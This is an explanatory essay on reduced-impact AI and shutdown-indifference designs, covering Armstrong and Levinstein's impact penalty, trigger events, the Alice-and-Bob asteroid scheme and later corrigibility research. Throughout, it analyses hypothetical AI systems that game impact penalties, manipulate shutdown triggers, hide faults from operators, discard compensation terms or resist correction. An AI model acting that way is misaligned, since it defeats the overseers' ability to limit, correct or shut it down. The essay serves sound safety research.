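Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's utility as U = u − μR, where u is an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, R measures impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They cap u but not R, so a large enough impact penalty outweighs any gain in u. Let X be the event that the start signal gets through and the AI turns on. R compares the probabilities of possible worlds given X with their probabilities given not-X.

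Any two worlds differ in the positions of their atoms, so R has to ignore most details. One version picks out billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and groups together all worlds in which they have the same values. If V is such a group, then

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|,

where the maximum runs over all the groups. An AI that took over the world would disturb some of these quantities, while one that made a few extra paperclips would not. Designers have to leave out anything tied directly to activation, such as the AI's own electricity consumption.

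Accidents that the AI can't foresee don't count as side effects. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this happens to swing a close election. Armstrong's forum post *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) explains that the AI must first estimate the probability of each outcome in both worlds, then subtract one from the other. If each of 1,000 towns is as likely to be hit by a hurricane in one world as in the other, the difference for each town is zero. Comparing actual outcomes would nearly always show a difference, because the hurricane would hit different towns in the two worlds.

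Designers can make the start signal fail as rarely as they like, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is. Armstrong and Levinstein make the signal almost certain to work, since people who build an AI want to use it. In an earlier design, from *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, one AI writes the code for another, and a random process copies the code across with probability 1/2. The failure rate does affect what people can check. In 100 runs at even odds, they would see about 50 worlds without the second AI, but at one failure in a million they would almost certainly see none and would have to rely on the AI's own model for the comparison.

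### A budget cut or a broken signal

The comparison is fair only if the AI is the only difference between the two worlds, and whether it is depends on what keeps the AI off. Suppose an AI plans a factory's production. Demand slumps in 10 out of 100 possible years, and the factory then lays off half its workers whoever does the planning. In one case, the directors cut the AI's budget and leave it off in 9 of the slump years and 1 of the normal ones. In the other, they try to start the AI every year, but a random fault occasionally blocks the start signal. The table assumes that the AI does nothing even when it is running.

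| What leaves the AI off | Chance of layoffs with the AI on | Chance of layoffs with the AI off | Measured impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cut | 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 0.89 |
| Random fault | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 0 |

If the budget cut is the trigger event, an idle AI appears to have saved hundreds of jobs and incurs a penalty for it. The AI can avoid the penalty by raising the probability of layoffs to 90 per cent in the world where it runs, so that the two worlds match. If the random fault is the trigger, causing layoffs would only add to the penalty.

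If the activation event has to be a human decision, designers could have the AI compare worlds with the same background information. In a known slump, layoffs are certain with or without the AI, so the gap between the worlds disappears. But it comes back if the directors acted on something the AI doesn't know, such as a private warning that a big customer was leaving. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that one could use counterfactuals about what the activation event causes instead of conditioning on it, though they use conditioning for simplicity. The two methods agree when the event is a random signal.

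### When people start it again

The random fault also has a weakness, because the directors still want the AI after a broken signal and an engineer will probably send the signal again. The world "without" the AI would then contain the same AI an hour late. A budget cut avoids this problem because the directors have decided to do without the AI.

Suppose μ is 10 and the AI has two plans. One is to reschedule shifts, which earns 0.3 and has no measurable impact. The other is to buy up the region's steel, which earns 1 and is certain to wreck other firms, which would otherwise survive. The last column assumes that engineers restart the AI after 95 per cent of failures and that the restarted AI follows the same plan.

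| Plan | Score if nobody restarts the AI | Score if people usually restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Reschedule shifts | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Buy up the steel | 1 − 10 × 1 = −9 | 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 |

Buying the steel then looks harmless because the steel would be gone anyway. An AI that expects its restarted copy to buy the steel regardless does even worse by rescheduling, which then scores 0.3 − 10 × 0.95 = −9.2. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a similar fault in two AIs that each take over if the other fails, and credits Armstrong with noticing it. An AI might also build its own backup so that its later actions seem to change nothing.

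Armstrong and Levinstein leave the details to two forum posts. *Humans get different counterfactuals* describes a start signal that passes through two stages. The first blocks it 1 time in 100 and the second perhaps 1 time in a million, and people can't tell which stage has failed. If the AI doesn't start, they put the probability that the first stage failed at about 9,999 in 10,000. As with erasures at 1 in 100, they can prepare for this, perhaps by promising to leave the AI off. A low-impact AI doesn't seem to need the second stage, since a 1 per cent failure could serve as the baseline by itself. The promise is the harder part because few people would keep it if an asteroid were on the way.

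The other post, *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), subtracts from the AI's utility the amount it would expect if it had never started. Adapted to the factory, this leaves 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for the steel, and the penalty lowers this to −0.45. Rescheduling leaves 0.015, so the AI reschedules. But this works only if the AI treats its copy's choice as matching its own. If it takes the copy's choice as fixed, it subtracts the same amount from both plans and their ranking does not change.

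### What a later observer could detect

Another measure of impact is whether anyone could later find out that the AI had run. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record remains. If we can't tell from all the evidence available today whether this person existed, they probably had very little impact.

The exact definition of R starts with all the data present in the world at some later time, say 50 years after X. An ideal reasoner receives a growing random sample of these data, and R is the share it needs before the evidence favours "on" or "off" by about ten to one. A tiny sample would reveal an AI that had remade the planet, whereas detecting one that had changed little might take nearly all the data. As published, the definition makes R larger for the AI that changes less, so designers would have to reverse it before using it as a penalty.

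Such an AI needs to run where people can't observe it. In Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI* (2013), it works in a closed room for an hour, after which it is overwritten and the room is shaken vigorously. The later paper also recommends a box, so that people can't see that the AI is running, because seeing this would itself change the world. A box should also help prevent restarts, because people who can't see a failure have no reason to send the signal again.

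A commenter on the 2013 post objected that a powerful AI could run amok for 49 years and then spend the last year putting everything back. The reply was that it would have to recreate people, their memories and the art they would have made, and also deal with light that had already left the solar system. Designers could make this harder by giving the imagined observer more precise data about distant places. These obstacles don't remove the AI's incentive to try, but the cap on u reduces it, because an AI whose goal is only 1,000 paperclips would gain little from 49 years of freedom.

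### Letting a useful effect through

An AI that has no effect on the world is not much use. Armstrong and Levinstein think it unsafe to lower μ until the AI does something, because the first setting at which it acts may already be dangerous. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight of a related penalty during use, with formal guarantees on the rate of violations. This is an improvement for frequent small errors, but a low rate is of little help if a single violation would be a disaster.

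A second option exempts the AI's message from the penalty. In the 2013 post's example, an AI supplies coordinates for a laser to vaporise a comet. R then compares worlds that contain the same message, with the AI on or off. In the "off" worlds, random fluctuations in a gas type the message. They would hardly ever produce the right coordinates, but the comparison assumes that they did. Daniel Dewey pointed out that anyone who saw a coherent message would conclude that the AI had been started some other way, perhaps by a cosmic ray. The condition therefore has to specify that the gas typed it. With this exemption, the penalty still blocks other routes of influence but does not make the message any less dangerous.

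Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest exempting a chosen result from the low-impact requirement. In their example, an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and if the AI is off, a stock is picked at random instead. A year later, people announce whether the stock beat all the others. The AI has to keep its impact low only among worlds where they announce success, which a random pick would achieve 1 time in 1,000. The AI can therefore make success far more likely, but the world afterwards must look like one in which a random pick happened to succeed.

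### Alice, Bob and the asteroid

Designers can use several AIs to get a large effect while keeping the penalty on the message. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and people need two coordinates to aim a laser at it. One AI, Alice, starts if X happens and supplies the x-coordinate. Another, Bob, starts if a separate event Y happens and supplies the y-coordinate.

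| | Bob on | Bob off |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice on** | Laser hits the asteroid | Asteroid hits Earth |
| **Alice off** | Asteroid hits Earth | Asteroid hits Earth |

Alice cares only about the worlds where Bob is off, which is a case of effective disbelief. In those worlds, the laser misses whatever she does, so giving the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact, and she gives it. Bob reasons the same way about the worlds where Alice is off. If each start signal fails 1 time in 1,000, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that both AIs run and the Earth survives. In the first version, *High impact from low impact* (2015), each AI instead assumed that the other's output had been scrambled.

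One commenter there thought the trick would fail because Alice must allow some chance that people get the y-coordinate by other means. This seems a minor problem, because if that chance is 1 in 10,000, her answer changes the odds of survival by only 1 in 10,000. Another commenter extended the scheme to yes-or-no questions. One AI answers an unimportant question that is too hard for people, and the other says whether the question people care about has the same answer, so neither output alone helps people guess that answer better than chance.

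A more serious objection is that Alice measures her impact in a doomed world. As a third commenter suggested, she could finance herself with a Ponzi scheme by selling only to people who won't ask for their money before the asteroid lands. The harm would still occur in the real world, but not in the worlds where she measures her impact. In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015), the laser is imperfect and the asteroid might miss. If the asteroid misses 10 per cent of the time, Alice has to count later harms at about a tenth of their weight.

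In *High impact from low impact, continued* (2015), Armstrong identified what he called a critical flaw in his own scheme. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Her penalty covers the robot's behaviour only when Bob is off, but Bob is almost always on. Armstrong's tentative answer was to forbid any output from which a superintelligent observer could work out that Bob's state mattered, since a robot that ignores Bob should be as safe with him as without him. The scheme also needs Alice and Bob to stay apart. If they are mobile robots and meet, each sees something it has to treat as absent, and Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the robots' behaviour then becomes undefined.

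### Cancelling the good with the bad

All of these measures count benefits as well as harms as impact. Arbital describes an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been. The AI might also edit its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing.

The discussion of the 2012 post includes a stranger case, in which an AI answers "yes" to a harmless question, the reader sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane in Florida. To cancel this effect, the AI breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. One reply was that impact depends on the AI's beliefs, and a sneeze hardly changes its estimate of the chance of a hurricane. That answers the objection for effects the AI can't predict, but the AI can foresee that a cancer cure will save lives. A second reply was that if u can't exceed 1, the AI would do better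 to do nothing than to carry out a plan with a penalty above 1. This holds as long as R includes the effects of the cancelling work, but the AI does that work to make R small.

The problem gets worse over time. After ten years of AI planning, the factory has new products and suppliers, while in the "off" world it might have closed. Every lasting improvement keeps the actual world different from the "off" world, so the AI always has a reason to undo it.

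### Other baselines

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separates the choice of baseline, the state that the world is compared with, from the choice of how to measure distance from it. The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. In one of the paper's examples, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent penalized for departures from the starting state has a reason to take the dish away, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is instead a world where the agent never acts, the customer eats the dish in the baseline too, so the agent leaves it alone.

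That second baseline, which closely resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's, fails in an example where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. Suppose the reward is 10, and the agent loses 1 for every step on which the world differs from the baseline. With eight steps left, saving the vase for good earns a net 2, while putting it back after one step earns about 9. The agent therefore puts the vase back and lets it break.

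Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase and nets 9 by leaving it safe. The baseline also stays close to the real world. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same baseline. In effect, each step has its own activation event, but "off for one step" isn't always a sensible comparison, because a robot in the middle of pouring molten metal would spill it.

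Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), by a partly different team, made the opposite recommendation. In its example, an agent has to open a door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. In a baseline that runs from the beginning, the vase stays intact, so the agent closes the door.

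Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both cancel an earlier effect, but people want only the first. Comparing "on" and "off" worlds cannot distinguish the two without some idea of which effects are good. Arbital makes much the same point about allowed consequences. The need for such a judgment is a problem for the whole approach, which was meant to spare designers from specifying what people value.

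*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares the two worlds by their value to people rather than by their contents. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the AI, starting from the same state of the world. The orthogonal value, typically far lower, is what they would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences. If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is −900, an AI that breaks a vase and leaves people at 99 has lost them a thousandth of the difference, while one that leaves them at −400 has lost them half.

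On this scale a cancer cure puts the AI above the baseline, so the AI has nothing to cancel. But the calculation needs people's true preferences, which makes it better suited to analysing risks than to serving as an AI's goal. It also takes the world without the agent as given, so anyone who applies it still has to decide whether people in that world would build another agent.

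## Why a faulty trigger undoes the uses built on it

People restart an AI that fails to start, ask again when an answer disappears, and cut the power when an off button doesn't work. Each response spoils a different design, which suggests a general argument:

1. Every guarantee in these designs is a theorem that assumes something about the trigger.
2. Where the assumption is false, a capable agent can gain by exploiting it.
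3. Designs for shutdown, for question-answering and for low impact rest on the same assumption.
4. A defect in the trigger will therefore reappear in all of them.

### How far the argument holds

Effective disbelief needs an event whose probability no policy can change. *Human Control* lists four conditions for its result about compensated designs. A person must stay vigilant even though the agent plans as if no shutdown request could come, the agent must still be able to obey, every instruction must have a probability above zero under every policy, and shutting down must do no harm. Even when all four hold, the result covers only the requests that people actually make under the agent's policy, not requests that would come as a surprise.

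A false assumption removes the guarantee, but the agent may still behave well, so the claim about gain is too strong. The concert-venue robot gave out wristbands honestly even though its rewards didn't strictly meet the independence condition. An agent also has to give something up to exploit a fault, which is why the off-button problem left a safe range for the shutdown reward. A more capable agent gives up less when it misleads an operator, so good behaviour from a weak agent is poor evidence that a trigger is sound.

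In a forum comment, Armstrong described a single recipe for several uses, in which the erasure of an answer or the change of utility function depends on a random event that the AI can't manipulate. But the designs need different things from that event. An oracle that knows people will read its answer loses its only reason to be accurate. A low-impact AI's penalty still works if the AI knows that its start signal got through, because the penalty compares conditional probabilities. Leaking the seed of a random-number generator would therefore ruin the oracle and the stand-in button but not the low-impact penalty.

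People's responses are a more general threat because they can spoil all three kinds of design even when the random device works perfectly. The argument therefore holds for this defect but is overstated for the others.

### Five conditions on a trigger

A trigger that could support all of these designs would have to meet five conditions:

1. Its probability is above zero and below one.
2. The agent can't influence it, or swap it for another event with the same odds.
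3. It is independent of everything else the agent values.
4. The agent gets no sign of the outcome before it acts.
5. The world in which it occurs is close to the one people care about.

Some designs can do without one of these requirements. For causal indifference, *Human Control* drops the requirement that the trigger have a positive probability, because an intervention gives a value even to a request that never comes.

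An event that the agent's actions can't affect may still not be independent of what the agent values. A farm robot that earns reward only if it rains tomorrow can't affect the weather, but it plans as if rain were certain and never waters the crops. An agent that can build devices can also create the dependence itself, as in the lottery problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies a robot that can block or cause its own shutdown, and treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. The command's probability can still depend on the task, because operators usually press a button in response to how the task is going. A real press would therefore still carry information about the task.

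To meet the condition about advance signs, Armstrong's comment suggests using the result of a past process that someone has recorded but not yet revealed. The agent can't change the past, but the record has to exist somewhere, and an agent that finds it knows the outcome. If the agent can overwrite the record before anyone reads it, it can also influence the trigger.

The table gives the condition most at risk in each design.

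| Design | Condition most at risk | How it fails | What the AI then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensated off button | No influence | The agent can arrange a press | Has itself shut down when it is unlucky |
| Off button with a stand-in event | A similar world | Operators cut the power after a failed press | Hides faults so that nobody wants to press |
| Oracle with erasure | A similar world | People ask again or read another oracle's answer | Moves towards a self-confirming prediction |
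| Low-impact AI | A similar world | Engineers restart the AI | Counts damage as if it would have happened anyway |

### How much a small leak is worth

A leak is a way for the agent to shift the trigger's probability slightly. The figures here are illustrations, not measurements.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of about 1 if the trigger occurs and nothing otherwise, and the trigger has a probability of one in a million. If the agent does better work and raises that reward from 0.9 to 1, its expected reward rises by about 11 per cent. If it finds an action that adds another one in a million to the trigger's probability, its expected reward doubles. It would therefore let the quality of its work fall by almost half to get that increase in probability.

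| Probability of the trigger | Rise in score from adding one in a million | Score if the agent makes the trigger certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100 per cent | 1,000,000 times as high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 per cent | 10,000 times as high |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 per cent | 100 times as high |
| 1 in 2 | 0.0002 per cent | Twice as high |

Hudson makes a related criticism of Thornley's proposal, under which an agent treats even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed.

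The direction of the incentive depends on the sign of the score. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention the negative squared error, −(F − o)², as a common way to score an oracle. This score is never above zero, and the oracle gets zero if no erasure happens, so an oracle that can't predict perfectly has an incentive to prevent the erasure. If its average squared error is 4, halving the chance of an erasure raises its expected score as much as halving that error to 2.

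The other version of the rule, F² − (F − o)², leads to the same answers but creates the opposite incentive. For a company with an expected profit of 6, the average reward is 36, so the oracle has an incentive to cause an erasure. Designers could instead add a constant to the negative squared error. A constant of 4 makes the oracle indifferent when the expected squared error is 4, but it would still have an incentive to cause an erasure on easier questions and prevent one on harder questions. Designers face the same difficulty when choosing the reward for shutdown.

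In a low-impact design, a rare trigger causes a different problem, because other events that leave the AI off can be far more common. Suppose the random fault blocks the start signal once in a million years of operation, while the factory's directors cut the AI's budget once in 10,000 years, nine times out of ten in a slump. Budget cuts then account for about 99 per cent of the worlds without the AI. The chance of layoffs in those worlds is about 89 per cent, against 10 per cent with the AI on, so even an idle AI seems to have a large impact. The penalty has to compare the world with the AI on to worlds where the fault kept it off, and the AI's model must be able to tell the fault from a budget cut.

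### Limiting the damage

One reply is to make the trigger more frequent. If it fires 1 time in 100, a leak of one in a million adds so little that almost any loss of score deters the agent. This suits an oracle, whose users can put up with losing one answer in 100. It suits an off button much less, since about one press in 100 would fail if the stand-in event happened that often. A more frequent trigger also offers little protection against large leaks, because an agent that can force the trigger still multiplies its score by 100.

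Another reply is to penalise influence on the trigger. If a triggered reward is worth 1 and the penalty applies whether or not the trigger occurs, a penalty of more than 1 per unit of probability shifted outweighs the gain, however rare the trigger. If the penalty applied only when the trigger occurred, it would have to be above 500,000 to stop the one-in-a-million leak.

Detecting the influence is harder. Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for deception gives it a reason to search for exotic ways of changing people's beliefs that don't fit the penalty's definition of deception. They compare adding the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, and would rather build a system that doesn't search for such methods.

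*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the agent's goals instead of adding a penalty to one of them. The agent uses a lower-ranked goal only to choose among policies that do equally well on the higher ones. One of the higher goals requires the agent to leave the predicted probability of a successful shutdown unchanged, and the ordinary task comes last. The paper proves that this gives exact corrigibility in a single-step setting. No amount of task reward can justify influence that changes the predicted probability. The ranking does not prevent influence that the prediction misses, so it resolves the concern about the size of the penalty but not the one about exotic methods.

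A third reply is to accept small leaks. This is reasonable for an agent that can't do much with them, but rare triggers weaken the usual deterrents. An agent that can double its score by tampering will do so even if there is almost a 50% chance that operators catch it and stop it before the random draw. Being caught afterwards matters to it only in the rare worlds where the trigger occurs.

Thorstad offers a more modest target: good shutdown behaviour only in specified circumstances. Designers could then exclude the conditions under which they know a trigger leaks. But those circumstances determine which rule applies to the agent, so they act as a trigger too. The restriction therefore helps only when the agent can't influence them either.

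### What a perfect trigger leaves unsolved

Even if a trigger meets all five conditions, the agent might still discard the compensation term. Armstrong considered this in 2010 by treating the compensation as a filter on the utility function. Filtering twice has the same effect as filtering once. For the factory robot, the first pass already makes both branches worth 100, so a second pass changes nothing. Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to replace one filtered utility function with another, as long as the filter didn't put it at a disadvantage, as it could if a rival swore to blow up every AI that had the filter. The AI might also keep the filter but raise the utility of defecting in worlds where the trigger event never happens, which the filter doesn't cover. Armstrong concluded that keeping a self-improving AI indifferent would take great care.

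The later work is less optimistic. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the correction an agent receives when its reward function changes isn't stable. Deleting it wouldn't change the agent's expected reward, so saving a little memory would be reason enough to do so. Arbital sets a higher standard, that the AI should want to preserve its switch and the switch's effect even when it can modify itself.

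Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward. If the old reward is worth 100 and the new one 20, the ordinary correction is 80, which brings the total to 100. Subtracting only 99 per cent of the new reward makes the correction 80.2 and the total 100.2. The agent now benefits slightly from doing well after the change, which should make the correction more stable. But if a button press causes the change, the agent also gains 0.2 by getting the button pressed. It would also sacrifice 1 unit of the old reward to gain more than 100 of the new. Subtracting even less of the new reward makes the correction more stable but the agent less indifferent.

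Successors are a separate problem because the compensated agent won't accept even a trivial loss to make the machines it builds obey. Hudson's penalty for building agents that would refuse updates has to exceed the difference between the best and worst scores available. Hudson also gives those machines the free option to refuse updates, which removes the motive for building them to resist, and proves that acceptance of updates then passes from each machine to the ones it builds. The penalty needs a list of actions to penalize, and Hudson suggests, as a short-term approximation, listing those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

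All of this assumes that the agent has the goal its designers wrote. Most current systems acquire their behaviour through training, and whether interruptions distort that behaviour can depend on the training algorithm. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare two standard algorithms that learn how valuable each action is. Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available in the next situation, so an operator's interruption there doesn't affect the update. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so a forced stop lowers the estimates for the actions that led to it. If the agent's own choice would have been worth 100 and the forced stop 0, and the algorithm moves a tenth of the way towards each new figure, the correction to Sarsa's estimate has to add back 10 (ignoring discounting for delay).

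*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that such guarantees are specific to an algorithm and hold only in the limit of learning, so they provide little evidence about deployed agents in general.

Hudson's method has an advantage here because the agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any change the action makes to the agent's goal comes too late to affect that reward. Hudson proves that this protection survives some errors in what the agent learned, provided it still cares only about the immediate reward. A further result shows that if an agent can always find another action that differs only in which goal it ends up with, this protection is possible only for goals that judge actions without regard to their results. This limits the protection's use in indifference designs, which usually judge actions by their results.

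Researchers don't know whether training produces the right goal at all. Christiano argues that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility self-correcting, so that a roughly corrigible model would help people fix its remaining faults. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined whether training instead produces models that protect their own goals by default, but leaves the question open. *The Veto Variable* finds no result that settles this. A better trigger wouldn't settle it either, because a model protecting some other goal has no reason to follow the compensated one.
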